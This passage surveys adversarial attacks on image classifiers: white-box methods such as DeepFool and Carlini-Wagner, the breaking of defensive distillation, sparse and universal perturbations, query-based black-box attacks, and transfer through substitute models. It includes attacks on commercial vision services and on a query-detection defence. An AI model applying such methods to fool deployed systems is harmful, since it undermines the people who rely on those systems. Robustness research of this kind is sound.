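The constant c sets the price of a larger perturbation. In the two-input example, with cross-entropy as the loss, c = 4 makes change so expensive that the best solution has length 0.72, and the picture is still a cat. With c = 0.5 the label changes, but the length is 1.44, well above what is needed. The right value is 2.5, which gives a length of 1. The attacker can't know this value in advance and has to solve the whole problem again for each c. (The paper describes a search for the minimum c that works. That would be right if c multiplied the loss, but in the formula as printed the largest successful c gives the smallest perturbation.)

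This procedure finds only an approximate answer because a network's loss is not convex. It would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, with a single valley.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, did away with the search over c. Their attack treats the network as linear near the current image, jumps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. For two classes, with f as the score and ∇f as its gradient, the step is

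r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

In the two-input example, the step is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which gives the exact answer immediately. In a curved classifier, the first step may fall short. If the true score after that step were 1 instead of 0, and the gradient were still (3, 4), the next step would add (−0.12, −0.16), for a total length of 1.2. Since the steps tend to stop exactly on the boundary, the attack then enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

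With more than two classes, there are several boundaries. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one by dividing the gap between the current class's score and the rival's by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary, so the attack is untargeted. The ℓ∞ version divides by the sum of the absolute gradient values instead, which gives the 5/7 in the example.

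On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took over 50. On an ImageNet network, the perturbations averaged 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. These comparisons put FGSM at a disadvantage because it limits the ℓ∞ norm rather than the ℓ2 norm measured here, and because the test used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

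DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed it came close. A slower attack soon found much smaller perturbations.

### The Carlini and Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the form of Szegedy's problem and tested its parts one by one. They built an attack for each of the three norms, all targeted. The ℓ2 version solves

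minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

where g is a margin loss computed from the network's scores z before softmax, and t is the target class:

g = max(largest other score − z_t, −κ)

Suppose the earlier classifier scores cat 5, dog 2 and car 0, and the target is dog. The margin is 5 − 2 = 3, and the attack has to reduce it to zero. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once dog's score equals cat's, and after that the attack can improve its objective only by shrinking the perturbation. With a larger κ, the attack continues until dog leads by κ, which gives a more confident error.

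Here c multiplies the loss rather than the size, so a small c favors a small change over a successful one. In the two-input example, c = 0.2 produces a change of length 0.5 and leaves the score at 2.5. At c = 0.4 the length is exactly 1. Any larger c has the same solution, because the loss is flat beyond the boundary. On a real network, though, when c is large the first steps move straight toward the target label, almost regardless of size, and the search settles further from the original image. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds by repeatedly narrowing a range. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, and values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations.

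Carlini and Wagner use a change of variables to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Their attack searches over an unrestricted number w for each pixel value and sets the new value to ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST and found that the choice changed the average perturbation by up to a factor of three. Attacks using cross-entropy, the usual loss in earlier work, always succeeded, but for randomly chosen targets their perturbations were about a quarter larger than those from the margin loss. Another loss, based directly on the target's softmax probability, needed an average weight c of about a million. That probability hardly changes near the clean image and then rises steeply, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

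The other two norms need different methods because neither gives a helpful gradient. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, so the search keeps reducing one change while another grows. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% after each success. In the two-input example, the threshold would go from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and the attack would fail at 0.66 because it needs a change of at least 0.71.

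For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack, find the pixel that contributed least, freeze it at its original value, and repeat until the attack fails. In the example, the ℓ2 solution (−0.6, −0.8) lowers the score by 1.8 through the first input and by 3.2 through the second, so the attack would freeze the first input. The next run would then lower the second input by 1.25.

On ImageNet, the new ℓ2 attack needed perturbations with an average length of 0.32 for the easiest of 100 target classes, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.17 and 0.85. The advantage was smaller under ℓ∞, where the basic iterative method came close and did slightly better on CIFAR-10 when targeting the easiest class. The new ℓ2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

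### What happened to defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed these attacks partly to test defensive distillation, a defence that looked very strong at the time. It trains two networks of the same size. The first learns from the plain labels as usual, but its softmax divides all scores by a "temperature" T, such as 100, which makes the output percentages less extreme. The second learns to reproduce those percentages instead of the labels, at the same temperature, and runs with T = 1 when in use.

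In the original tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also worked against FGSM.

The protection was mostly a numerical accident. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In one case, the absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 on average before distillation and 482 after it. At T = 1, softmax turns such scores into 100% for one class and 0% for the rest, and the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Attacks that relied on this gradient failed, although adversarial images still existed. Croce and Hein later designed their DLR loss to avoid the same problem.

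Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first showed that defensive distillation could be defeated by modifying an existing attack. After they shrank the scores before softmax and made two other minor changes, the attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their own three attacks did not need these changes because the margin loss uses the scores directly. All three succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

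Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates the benefit on CIFAR-10, where the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but on MNIST it rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. Carlini and Wagner also could not explain why FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after they rescaled the scores.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

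One of the attacks that distillation had stopped was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It is a white-box attack that changes few pixels but may change each of them completely. The Jacobian is a table of gradients that gives the effect of every pixel on every class, and not only on the loss. JSMA works as follows:

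1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. For each pixel, find how much brightening it would raise the target class (a) and how much it would change all the other classes together (b).
3. Give the pixel a saliency of a × |b| if a is positive and b is negative. Otherwise give it zero.
4. Brighten the most salient pixels fully, and repeat until the network outputs the target or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

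Very few single pixels pass the test in step 3, so in practice the attack scores pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which makes them a strong pair.

On MNIST, JSMA reached the chosen label 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. It scores pairs of values at each step, which becomes impractical on large images. Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations on an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels. JSMA also keeps every pixel it selects, while their ℓ0 attack starts with all pixels and discards the useless ones. In their MNIST tests with random targets, JSMA changed 56 pixels on average and their attack changed 16.

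Later sparse attacks, apart from gradient-free ones such as the one-pixel attack, mostly differ in how they get a usable gradient out of a count. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation. Each change δᵢ contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the total is close to the number of substantial changes and has a gradient. After each step the attack resets the smallest changes to zero. It resets more of them while the image fools the network, and fewer while it does not.

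Against an ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero needed to change a median of 5 of the roughly 150,000 values in an image. Against three networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the medians were 3, 13 and 23. The median of 3, for a network with adversarial training, is not evidence that the training weakened it, because images that a network already mislabels count as needing no changes, which lowers the median for a less accurate network.

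A new attack usually beats earlier ones in the paper that introduces it. To check such results, Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation. Only a few clearly outperformed the rest, different implementations of the same attack gave different results, and the code contained five programming errors. According to the σ-zero paper, σ-zero did best among the ℓ0 attacks in this benchmark, though the two papers share several authors.

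*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) returns to a fixed budget, here a set number of pixels that can be changed to any colour. Its attack starts with random pixels and swaps some of them for others at each step. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to drop, which to add and what colour to give them, but keeps a swap only if the network's margin for the correct class falls.

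This check matters because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and turning a pixel from black to white is a large one. In the two-input example, the gradient predicts the effect of any change exactly. But on five ImageNet networks, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the size of the prediction was almost useless. When the attack accepted every swap without checking, it failed on between 9 and 24 percentage points more of the images.

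The attack cut the accuracy of a standard ImageNet network to 3.3% by changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture. Accuracy was 17.2% with 20 pixels and 0.9% with 100. Robustness, like the nearest adversarial image, depends on the norm. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave little protection against the sparse attack. At 50 pixels, three of four networks trained this way kept between 4.0% and 7.7% accuracy, and the fourth kept 26.4%. Training against sparse attacks helped more. On CIFAR-10, with 20 pixels, one network trained against sparse attacks kept 58.0% accuracy, while nine trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations kept between 3.1% and 11.8%.

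### One perturbation for most images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single one, v, that works on most images. If k(x) is the label that the network gives image x, v has to meet two conditions:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, where ξ is the size limit
- k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images

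The second condition compares the network's label with its earlier label, not the true one, so a change from one wrong label to another counts as a success.

The algorithm builds v up from many small perturbations. It starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. When v doesn't fool the network on an image, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, and adds that to v. Whenever v becomes longer than ξ, the algorithm projects it back to the limit, as PGD does. It makes several passes through the set, until v fools the network on a large enough share of the images.

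Suppose the two-input classifier has three cat pictures with scores of 5, 6.5 and 9, and the ℓ2 limit is 1.5. Ignoring DeepFool's small overshoot, the first picture gives v = (−0.6, −0.8). This lowers the second picture's score only to 1.5, so the algorithm adds (−0.18, −0.24), which brings the length of v to 1.3. The third picture would require a length of 1.8, which exceeds the limit, so the projection shortens v to (−0.9, −1.2). This lowers every score by 7.5, enough for the classifier to label the first two pictures as dogs but not the third.

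Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues learned their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet images and tested them on 50,000 others, using six networks. They set the size limit ξ to 2,000 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞ on the 0 to 255 scale, both about 4% of the average image's norm. The ℓ∞ perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the new images, and the ℓ2 ones 82% to 90%. A random perturbation with the same ℓ2 length changed the labels of only 10%. Even a perturbation learned from 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images.

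The networks assigned most of the perturbed images to a few "dominant" classes, although the algorithm did not target any particular class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Adding universal perturbations to the training images helped only a little. For one network, the fooling rate of a newly computed universal perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and further rounds of the same training did not reduce it further.

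### Why one perturbation can work so widely

The class boundaries near different images must have something in common for a universal perturbation to be this small. If they faced in unrelated directions, a fixed v would do no better than a random perturbation, which by the paper's estimate needs an ℓ2 length of about 20,000, ten times the limit.

The two-input classifier is the extreme case. Its boundary is one straight line, so the shortest way across is parallel to (3, 4) from everywhere, and one perturbation can convert any number of cats. (It pushes the dogs further from the boundary, so with only two classes it can't fool the network on both.)

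To test for something similar in a deep network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest ℓ2 perturbation for many images, each of which points straight at the nearest boundary. After scaling these perturbations to the same length, they found that describing them took far fewer independent directions than describing random vectors. They then generated a random combination of the 100 most important directions, with length 2,000. It changed the label of 38% of images not used in the calculation, compared with 10% for an entirely random perturbation.

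This supports the explanation but doesn't account for the whole effect, since the algorithm's own perturbation reached 85% on that network at the same length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to the algorithm choosing a good direction within the shared set. There is no single best direction, however, because when they shuffled the training images, they obtained perturbations that had similar textures but were nearly at right angles to each other.

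Universal attacks now extend beyond classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites versions for object detection and for segmentation, which labels every pixel of a scene, and *CaptionFool* (2026) builds on the method to attack models that write captions. The first paper concludes that universality is a fundamental property of adversarial examples and does not depend on a particular architecture. This appears to conflict with *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which cites several recent studies on the limitations of using perturbations designed for convolutional networks against vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Both findings can be true, because each kind of network may have boundaries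 that line up across images, but in different directions from the other kind.

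## Attacks that see only the model's answers

The attacks described so far all compute gradients from the model's parameters. Many classifiers run on a company's servers, where a user can submit an image and see the answer but cannot inspect the network. An attacker in this position, called a black-box attacker, must either train a substitute model or send altered images to the target and learn from its answers. Each image sent is a query, and researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs.

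The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the model returns. A score-based attack receives a score or probability for every class, such as 94.6% cat, 4.7% dog and 0.6% car. A label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, receives only the label "cat". According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, the strongest score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

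### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who receives scores can measure the gradient by trial, raising and lowering one pixel value slightly and comparing the results:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is a loss calculated from the scores, h is a small number, and eᵢ changes only pixel value i. The formula is called a finite difference. In the two-input classifier from the previous section, if f is the score itself and h is 0.0001, raising and lowering the first input by h moves the score from 5 to 5.0003 and 4.9997. The formula then gives 0.0006/0.0002 = 3, the first input's weight.

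Zeroth-order optimisation uses only a function's values, not its gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used it to rebuild Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack using only the network's outputs. The obstacle is the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient. Each pixel value takes two, so one full estimate for a 224 by 224 colour image takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries. Ten steps of PGD with gradients estimated this way would take about three million.

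ZOO therefore estimates the gradients of only 128 values in each round and changes those values straight away. On large images, it also searches for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit. For a network with inputs of 299 by 299 pixels, this reduces the number of values to adjust from 268,203 to 3,072.

On CIFAR-10, the untargeted version fooled the network on every image, with perturbations averaging 0.20 in ℓ2 length, compared with 0.18 for Carlini and Wagner's attack with full access. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds, or at most 384,000 queries per image, but its perturbations were about three times as long as Carlini and Wagner's. Targeted attacks on ImageNet needed far more queries. In one deliberately hard case, Chen and colleagues needed 15,227 rounds, about 3.9 million queries, to make the network label a bagel as a grand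 piano.

### Random directions and random squares

A method that needs fewer queries changes all the pixels at once in a random direction v and compares the scores at x + hv and x − hv. These two queries give the slope along v, and from it a noisy estimate of the whole gradient. An attack can succeed with a poor estimate, so the average of many noisy ones can be good enough long before the attacker has made 301,056 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that getting the signs right for the top 20% to 30% of gradient values is enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

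Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up on estimating the gradient and used random search. Under an ℓ∞ limit, their attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by the full ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set the change in each colour channel there to +ε or −ε at random.
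3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the correct class's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes.

On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. Each trial uses one query. With ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images on each of three ImageNet networks. Successful attacks took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average, with medians of 24, 11 and 1. The median of 1 means that the opening stripes alone usually fooled the third network. Bandits, an earlier attack that estimates gradients from random noise, averaged 394 to 957 queries on the same networks.

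The shape of the change strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random instead of grouping them into a square, the average on one network rose from 73 queries to 339. They argue that this happens because a convolutional network applies small square filters, and a square fills more of them completely than any other shape of the same area.

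Square Attack can also succeed where gradient masking hinders white-box attacks. Gradient masking is the general name for useless gradients like those of defensive distillation. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 reduced accuracy to 36.0% after 100 restarts, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% in a single run. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this kind of case.

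Square Attack remains effective. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), it succeeded on every selected image from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper's own method found much smaller perturbations, as expected, because Square Attack uses nearly all of the perturbation it is allowed from the first query.

### Changing a single pixel

The one-pixel attack also works from scores, but it changes only one pixel and lets that pixel take any colour. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) searches for the pixel with differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. The search starts with 400 candidates, each with two numbers for the pixel's position and three for its colour.

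In every round, the attack builds a rival for each candidate by taking one random candidate and adding half the difference between two others. If the three have horizontal positions of 10, 20 and 14, the rival's position is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. (The paper's printed formula has a plus sign where the usual rule has a minus.) The attack queries the model with each rival and keeps whichever of the pair raises the target class's score more, or lowers the correct class's score more. It runs for at most 100 rounds.

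Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey reports that this attack fooled three networks on 70.97% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another early survey, gives the same figures and adds that the images came from CIFAR-10. A later version of Su's paper has lower figures, especially for confidence, and separates the datasets:

| Test images | Networks | Images fooled | Average confidence |
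|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | Three | 63.5% to 72.9% | 65% to 79% |
| CIFAR-10, original | Three | 22.6% to 35.2% | 54% to 60% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.0% | 23% |

The survey's figure is close to the Kaggle results, which are the least representative. The test set from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, includes blurred, rotated and clipped pictures, some with bad pixels already in them. Su and colleagues also included pictures that the networks had mislabelled before the attack, whereas on the original CIFAR-10 they used only correctly labelled ones. Many of the Kaggle pictures were easy to attack, since changing pixels at random fooled two of the three networks on 50% and 42% of them.

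Image size probably explains part of the low ImageNet figure. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, while the ImageNet pictures in this test had 51,529, so changing one pixel alters about a fiftieth as much of the image. The search also covers less of a larger image. Its 400 starting candidates can include up to 39% of the positions in a CIFAR-10 picture but less than 1% of those in an ImageNet picture, and Su and colleagues did not increase the number of queries. A longer search might have fooled AlexNet more often. However, the test does not isolate the effect of size, because the network, the classes and the goal of the search also changed.

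Su and colleagues suggest that their results weaken the linearity hypothesis, since changing a single pixel can change the label without many small effects adding up. But their attack changed the pixel's colour values by an average of 123 to 158 steps out of 255, and the hypothesis concerns changes too small to see. Vulnerability to one-pixel attacks may be partly separate from vulnerability to the usual attacks. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to either kind may resist the other.

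*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies up to February 2026. Most tested convolutional networks on small benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Almost none tested vision transformers or the image part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The main progress has been in reducing the number of queries. OPPSLA, a newer method, generates short programs that choose the pixel, and needs about a third as many queries as differential evolution. Morshed and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across studies that used different data and networks. They also write in their abstract that a single pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification", but the ImageNet result (16% of images, at 23% confidence) does not support this for larger pictures.

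### Following the boundary with labels alone

If a model returns only a label, a tiny change to a clean image usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker learns nothing, as in OpenAI's airplane example. Every answer is informative at the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change often flips the label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already mislabels and move it towards the clean one.

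*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such method to work on large photographs. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from any picture that the model assigns to the target class. The attack then repeatedly takes a random step that keeps the distance to the clean image the same and, if the model still gives a wrong label, a small step towards the clean image. It undoes any step that restores the correct label.

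The attack also uses the model's answers to set the size of its steps. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of random sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, and the attack shortens them. Otherwise it lengthens them.

In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and altered it to look more like a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture showed a cat with no trace of the dog visible to a person, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

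The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks. On one ImageNet network, they were smaller than Carlini and Wagner's and slightly larger than DeepFool's. The attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to make them that small, but far fewer were enough for a change that was hard to see. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two of Clarifai's commercial services, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the names that the services returned. Most of those perturbations were much larger than those for ImageNet networks, and some were slightly noticeable.

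### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed step except to undo it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well, to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round has three stages:

1. Find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the mislabelled image and the clean one.
2. From that point, try B small random changes u₁ to u_B of equal length. Score each as φ = +1 if the model gives a wrong label and −1 if it gives the correct one, and average the changes with these signs: (φ₁u₁ + … + φ_B u_B) / B.
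3. Step in the resulting direction, away from the correct class, and return to stage 1.

Suppose the input to the two-input classifier is on the boundary and the attacker wants the label "dog". Raising either number gives "cat" and lowering either gives "dog". The signed average of these four trials is (−0.5, −0.5), about 8 degrees from the true perpendicular to the boundary, (−0.6, −0.8), so four yes-or-no answers give nearly the right direction without any scores. An image has far more dimensions, so HopSkipJump starts with 100 trials per round and uses more in later rounds.

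The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the clean image for attacks on an ImageNet network. For comparison, changing every value of an image this size by 8/255 gives a distance of 12.2.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
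| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

Reducing the number of queries matters to a real attacker. At the time, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would have taken about 11 minutes and 1.2 million about 11 hours. A service can also check for long runs of nearly identical pictures.

One line of later work tries to reduce the number of queries further while still estimating a direction, as HopSkipJump does. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, which carries over part of the earlier movement, and reports better query efficiency than 13 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

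The other line of work, for ℓ∞ limits, searches only for a pattern of signs. RayS starts by raising every pixel value equally. It then flips the sign for half of the image at a time, followed by quarters and smaller parts, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead start from a pattern based on the image's spatial frequencies, because a poor starting direction is hard to correct with fewer than 100 queries. They report that their attack escaped Blacklight every time, a defence that looks for suspicious sequences of queries.

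### The same restriction in psychophysics

Experimenters in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the stimulus, have the same problem as a label-only attacker. They can only show people images and record their answers, and cannot compute a gradient through a person's visual system. In a forced-choice experiment, where the participant must pick one of the answers offered, each trial produces a label but no scores.

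The Boundary Attack adjusts its steps much as some experiments on human perception adjust their difficulty. To find the smallest difference a person can detect, the experimenter makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes. HopSkipJump's signed average needs only yes-or-no answers, so in principle someone could compute it from a person's replies to the question "Is this still a cat?"

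Running these attacks on people would take too many trials to be practical. At three seconds per answer, attacking one image would take 50 minutes with 1,000 queries, almost 17 hours with 20,000, and 1,000 hours with the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million. People also get tired, remember earlier pictures and sometimes answer differently when they see the same picture again, while an ordinary classifier gives the same label every time. If such a search found no adversarial images for people, it would therefore be much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on a network.

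## Why adversarial images transfer between models

An attacker who cannot send a model thousands of queries can instead run a white-box attack on a different model and submit the resulting images to the target. This works if the images transfer, meaning that an adversarial image made for one model also fools another. The term also covers images made for a model that mislead people. Transfer is different from universality, which means that a single perturbation works on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations had both properties, since they also fooled ImageNet networks other than the one used to produce them.

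### Measuring transfer

The simplest measure of transfer is the share of adversarial images that the second model mislabels. This includes images that failed to fool the first model. Suppose an attack produces 100 images and 80 of them fool the first model. If the second model mislabels 40 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20, the simple rate is 42%, but the rate among images that fooled the first model is 50%. The simple measure also counts images that the second model would have mislabelled without any attack. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) avoids both problems by counting only images that both models labelled correctly before the attack and that then fooled the first model. For targeted attacks, the usual measure is the matching rate, the share of images to which the second model gives the attacker's chosen label.

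The first published transfer rates were often low. Szegedy and colleagues attacked two small MNIST networks that differed only in the width of their layers. Of the images made for the wider network, 20.3% also fooled the narrower one. The rate in the other direction was 6.6%.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Only 5.9% of the first network's adversarial images fooled the second, and 8.2% of the second's fooled the first. Both networks already mislabelled about 2% of clean digits. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rates rose to 43% and 27%.

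The two-input classifier from the earlier sections shows why transfer depends so much on the size of the perturbation. It multiplies its inputs by 3 and 4, and the smallest change that brings a score of 5 down to zero is (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose a second classifier multiplies the inputs by 4 and 3 and also gives the picture a score of 5. The same change lowers that score by 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, so the second classifier still outputs "cat", with a score of 0.2. A change 5% larger in the same direction fools both classifiers. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop at the first model's boundary, so the result can fail on a second model whose boundary is only slightly different.

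### Substitute models

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack classifiers hosted by companies, with access only to the labels. Their method trains a substitute to imitate the target:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Ask the target model to label them, and train the substitute on the answers.
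3. Change each image slightly in the direction that most affects the substitute's output for its label, and add the results to the set.
4. Return to step 2 with the larger set. After a few rounds, attack the substitute with FGSM and submit the images to the target.

Step 3 produces images where the substitute's output changes fastest, so the target's labels for them help locate the class boundaries. The substitute learned nothing useful from images of random noise. Each round doubles the set, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds.

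A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial images made with a substitute model at ε = 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 78.72% when Papernot and colleagues built the substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. That substitute labelled only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, so a substitute can be useful for an attack even if it classifies poorly. In similar tests, models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the images.

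These services were easier targets than the companies' names suggest. Papernot and colleagues had uploaded the training data themselves, and the services had automatically trained models on it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for customers' own data, unlike Google's Cloud Vision, which comes already trained on the company's images. The perturbation was also very large, at 77 of the 255 brightness steps.

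When Papernot and colleagues tested nine substitute designs, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76%. The substitute that copied the target's design had the highest rate, and removing the convolutional layers lowered the rate the most. They still concluded that the substitute's design has a limited effect on the attack.

### Transferring a chosen label

Most of these attacks were untargeted. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared untargeted and targeted transfer on five ImageNet networks: three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The tests used 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, and allowed an average (root mean square) change of about 23 brightness steps. Untargeted images made for one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time, but targeted images produced the chosen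 label on another network at most 4% of the time.

An untargeted adversarial image transfers if it leaves the region of the correct class on both networks, but a targeted one has to land in the same wrong class on both. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that networks assigned to points on a plane around one photograph, and found that no network used more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. The networks' boundaries lined up well close to the photograph, but further away the networks assigned different labels to the same points.

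To make the chosen label transfer, Liu and colleagues attacked four networks at once, raising the average probability that the four assigned to the target class. The share of images that a held-out fifth network labeled as the target rose to between 11% and 46%, with a somewhat larger perturbation. Untargeted images made on four networks with a smaller perturbation fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time. They also submitted targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and labels they did not know. They judged that 18% of the images made on four networks received a label close to the target, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

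### Keeping an attack from fitting one model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions. In most tests they made the adversarial images on a ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255, and measured how many of 1,000 images other networks mislabelled. Those networks included VGG-16 and Inception-v3, which are convolutional like ResNet-50, and the vision transformers Swin and ViT.

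| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Iterative, with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| Momentum and varied inputs | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| OPS, the best overall | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

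The basic iterative method fooled ResNet-50 twice as often as FGSM did, but it fooled every other network in the table less often than FGSM. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting. The method's ten steps follow details of ResNet-50's loss that other networks do not share, much as a network can fit accidental details of its training images.

Momentum reduces the influence of such details by adding up the gradients from all the steps so far:

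gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

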